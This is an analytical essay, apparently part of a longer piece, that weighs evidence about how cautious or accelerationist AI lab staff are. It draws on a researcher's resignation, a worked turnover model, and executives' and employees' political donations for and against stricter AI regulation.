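Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is unusual because he had also worked at OpenAI and compared the two companies' staff. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon says that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He says that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no competitor would be as responsible.

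If this is accurate, neither group is necessarily accelerationist. An OpenAI engineer who rarely thinks about catastrophe may have no opinion on how fast the field should move, and an Anthropic engineer may be racing reluctantly. Coxon could observe his colleagues' behavior much more easily than their views on pace.

He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, so he wasn't a safety specialist employed to look for risks. But his low opinion of both companies may have influenced how he described their staff.

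Two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, agreed with much of what he wrote but didn't resign. Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Staying at a lab is therefore poor evidence that someone is happy with its speed.

Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is generally true, the many senior people who have called for caution make lab employees as a whole look more worried than they are, and accelerationist views may be more common among junior staff. But junior employees may be less concerned simply because they have thought about the question less.

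Coxon's posts drew a lot of attention, but ordinary departures get almost none. If 10 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees left each year, about ten would leave every week, nearly all without a public explanation. An engineer who quit because safety reviews were too slow might start a company and never mention the reason. The resignations that make the news are therefore mostly protests against recklessness, even if other people leave because they find a lab too cautious.

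### How turnover changes a workforce

Departures and hiring can together change a company's mix of views fairly quickly. Suppose 20 percent of a company's 1,000 employees are cautious, and each year 25 percent of the cautious employees and 10 percent of the others leave. After two years, about 113 cautious employees and 648 others remain. If the company then hires 1,000 people, 10 percent of them cautious, the cautious share of its workforce will have fallen from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

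| | Cautious | Others | Cautious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| After one year | 150 | 720 | 17.2% |
| After two years, without hiring | 112.5 | 648 | 14.8% |
| After two years, with 1,000 recruits | 212.5 | 1,548 | 12.1% |

Departures lower the cautious share by 5.2 percentage points, and hiring lowers it by another 2.7. If nobody had left, the same 1,000 recruits would have lowered the share from 20 to 15 percent, almost as large a drop as the departures caused. But if 30 percent of the recruits were cautious, the share would rise to 23.4 percent despite the departures.

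When the cautious share falls, the accelerationist share doesn't necessarily rise by the same amount, because many people are neither. Suppose 200 of the 800 other employees were accelerationists and left at the same 10 percent a year. Without hiring, their share would rise from 20 to 21.3 percent in two years, while the cautious share would fall by four times as much.

OpenAI has grown so fast that people who worked there in late 2023 made up at most 17 percent of its staff by March 2026. Even if the cautious share of that group had fallen from 20 percent to zero, this would have lowered the company-wide share by at most 3.4 percentage points. The views of newer recruits matter far more, and the well-known departures provide no evidence about those views.

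### What executives gave

The group that Brockman funded, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, so it can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate its spending with candidates. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported its launch in August 2025. The group campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on data centers, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

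*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future and had each given $12.5 million by the end of June 2026. The donations strongly suggest that Brockman opposes some rules that could slow AI, though perhaps not all. Leading the Future says it supports federal rules. A nonprofit affiliated with it backed an Illinois AI bill but objected to its requirement for outside audits, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

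Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates.

Combining executives' donations with those of other employees would give a misleading picture of OpenAI. The figures in Fearn add up to about $635,000 from non-executive employees to candidates and super PACs on the pro-regulation side. If Brockman's gift were included, 95 percent of the money from OpenAI's staff would have gone to the side opposing stricter rules, even though only one executive was on that side and at least 17 employees were on the other.

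Some of those employees objected internally to Brockman's donations. In May they pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the company's relationship with Leading the Future. Lovely reports that on 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of the post in which OpenAI distanced itself from the group. By 1 October, Brockman had told employees that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) attributes his decision partly to an internal revolt.

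The revolt shows that opposition to Leading the Future was strong enough to matter, but it doesn't show that most employees shared it, because a few dozen researchers whom OpenAI couldn't easily replace might have had the same effect. Some opponents may have disliked Brockman's party politics more than his views on AI, since he and his wife also gave to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump.

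### What ordinary staff gave

Mission Local used federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 to break down political donations by employer. Its figures cover Bores, Scott Wiener (the California legislator behind SB 1047, who was also running for Congress) and several super PACs that favor regulation. They leave out Meta and xAI.

| Company | Gave to Bores | Gave to Wiener | Large gifts to super PACs |
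|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 people, $254,000 | 34 people, $200,000 | $2.2 million to Public First from five people, $790,000 to Dream NYC from one |
| OpenAI | 16 people, $86,000 | 17 people, $93,000 | $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance and $200,000 to Dream NYC, both from one person |
| Google DeepMind | No figure given | 4 people, $19,000 | $250,000 to Public First from one person |

The 45 Anthropic employees who gave to Bores were about 0.8 percent of the company's staff. The 16 from OpenAI were 0.4 percent of its March headcount of 4,500. Adding the two columns of donors would double-count the many people who gave to both candidates.

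A few people gave most of the money. Transformer's election database lists $5.29 million in gifts from individuals at Anthropic, of which Amodei gave $1 million and five other employees gave about $3.1 million. At OpenAI, seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, including $200,000 from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. He said his four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Dollar totals reflect how strongly a few wealthy people feel, so the number of donors is a better guide to how common a view is.

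Many of the largest donors at OpenAI seem to work on safety, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. But Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team at Anthropic that trains Claude's base models, gave $250,000 to Public First. At least one person whose job is to make AI more capable has therefore spent a lot of money to help candidates who would regulate it.

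As with the SB 1047 letter, a donation from an OpenAI employee is better evidence of the donor's own views than one from an Anthropic employee. Anthropic's staff gave to the same side as their chief executive, and some may have hoped to please him or help the company. OpenAI's staff donated to oppose their company's president, though OpenAI said employees were free to donate, which would have made this less risky.

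Another committee, AnthroPAC, drew donations from more of Anthropic's workforce. The database lists 384 contributions, some from recruiters and account executives, but far fewer donors, because many people gave several times. AnthroPAC was expected to support candidates from both parties, but it hadn't chosen any when Transformer described it in May. An employee could have contributed just to give Anthropic more influence in Washington, so these gifts are weak evidence of employees' views on regulation.

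### Donors the records miss

Federal records list individual donors only once their gifts to a committee add up to $200, so an engineer who gave Bores $50 probably wouldn't appear. Among the Anthropic employees listed, the median gift was $3,500, the most a person can give a candidate for a single election. The records therefore mostly cover people who are both rich and committed.

Only US citizens and permanent residents can donate. Labs recruit from all over the world, so this rule excludes many employees. If it excluded 30 percent of OpenAI's staff, donors to Bores would make up 0.5 percent of eligible employees, compared with 0.4 percent of all employees.

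Federal donation totals don't include gifts to state campaigns. Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to such campaigns in Massachusetts while legislators there were considering AI safety rules, as Beale reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (2026). Nonprofits that campaign on AI can also keep their donors' names private, so some gifts to them may not appear in any public record.

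The records contain mistakes too. Markov had left OpenAI by August 2024, but an older copy of Transformer's database lists him as an OpenAI employee who gave $10,700 to Bores and Wiener. In a group of 16 or 17 donors, one error changes the count by about 6 percent.

### Why people gave

Donors who support the same candidate can want different things. Several donors told Curi that they cared less about particular policies than about stopping industry money from silencing candidates. Someone with that motive could donate to Bores and still dislike the law he wrote. Wiener was running in San Francisco, where many lab employees live, and some of them may have supported him because of local issues. Donations from California to Bores, whose district was in New York, are probably better evidence of donors' views on AI.

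Effective altruism may also have increased the number of donors on the pro-regulation side. Transformer suggests that the movement's habit of giving wherever money will do the most good partly explains the scale of the donations. Many lab employees have pledged to give away much of their pay. If accelerationists lack a similar habit, they would donate less often even if they were just as numerous.

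Commercial rivalry is another possible motive. The researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Rivalry might explain some of the donations from Anthropic, but it can't explain why OpenAI employees gave to the side their competitor was funding.

Senior people sometimes donate to gain access to politicians. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found that the wife of Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown began giving to Republicans in April 2026, during the company's dispute with the Trump administration. The couple reportedly wanted to build relationships in Washington. Google executive Kent Walker gave $3,500 each to a Republican and a Democratic Senate candidate. These donations are weak evidence of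 how fast the donors want AI to advance.

### Why so few gifts went to the other side

Employees who oppose stricter rules had less reason to donate. Leading the Future had raised $75.8 million by the end of June, so a $5,000 gift would have added less than 0.01 percent to its funds. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000, and the same gift would have added 0.7 percent.

We can estimate how much this difference would have to matter. Suppose that 1,500 of OpenAI's 4,500 employees wanted stricter rules and 3,000 opposed them, and that one supporter in 90 gave money. About 17 supporters would have donated, close to the actual numbers for Bores and Wiener. If opponents were a tenth as likely to give, we would expect about three of them to donate, and the chance that none did would be less than 4 percent. If they were a hundredth as likely, that chance would be 72 percent.

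A majority of OpenAI's staff could oppose stricter rules without any of them giving to Leading the Future, but only if they were far more reluctant to donate than employees who support such rules. Some may also have given to Bores's opponents or to a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. The records are better evidence that few OpenAI employees were willing to spend their own money fighting AI regulation than that few disliked it.
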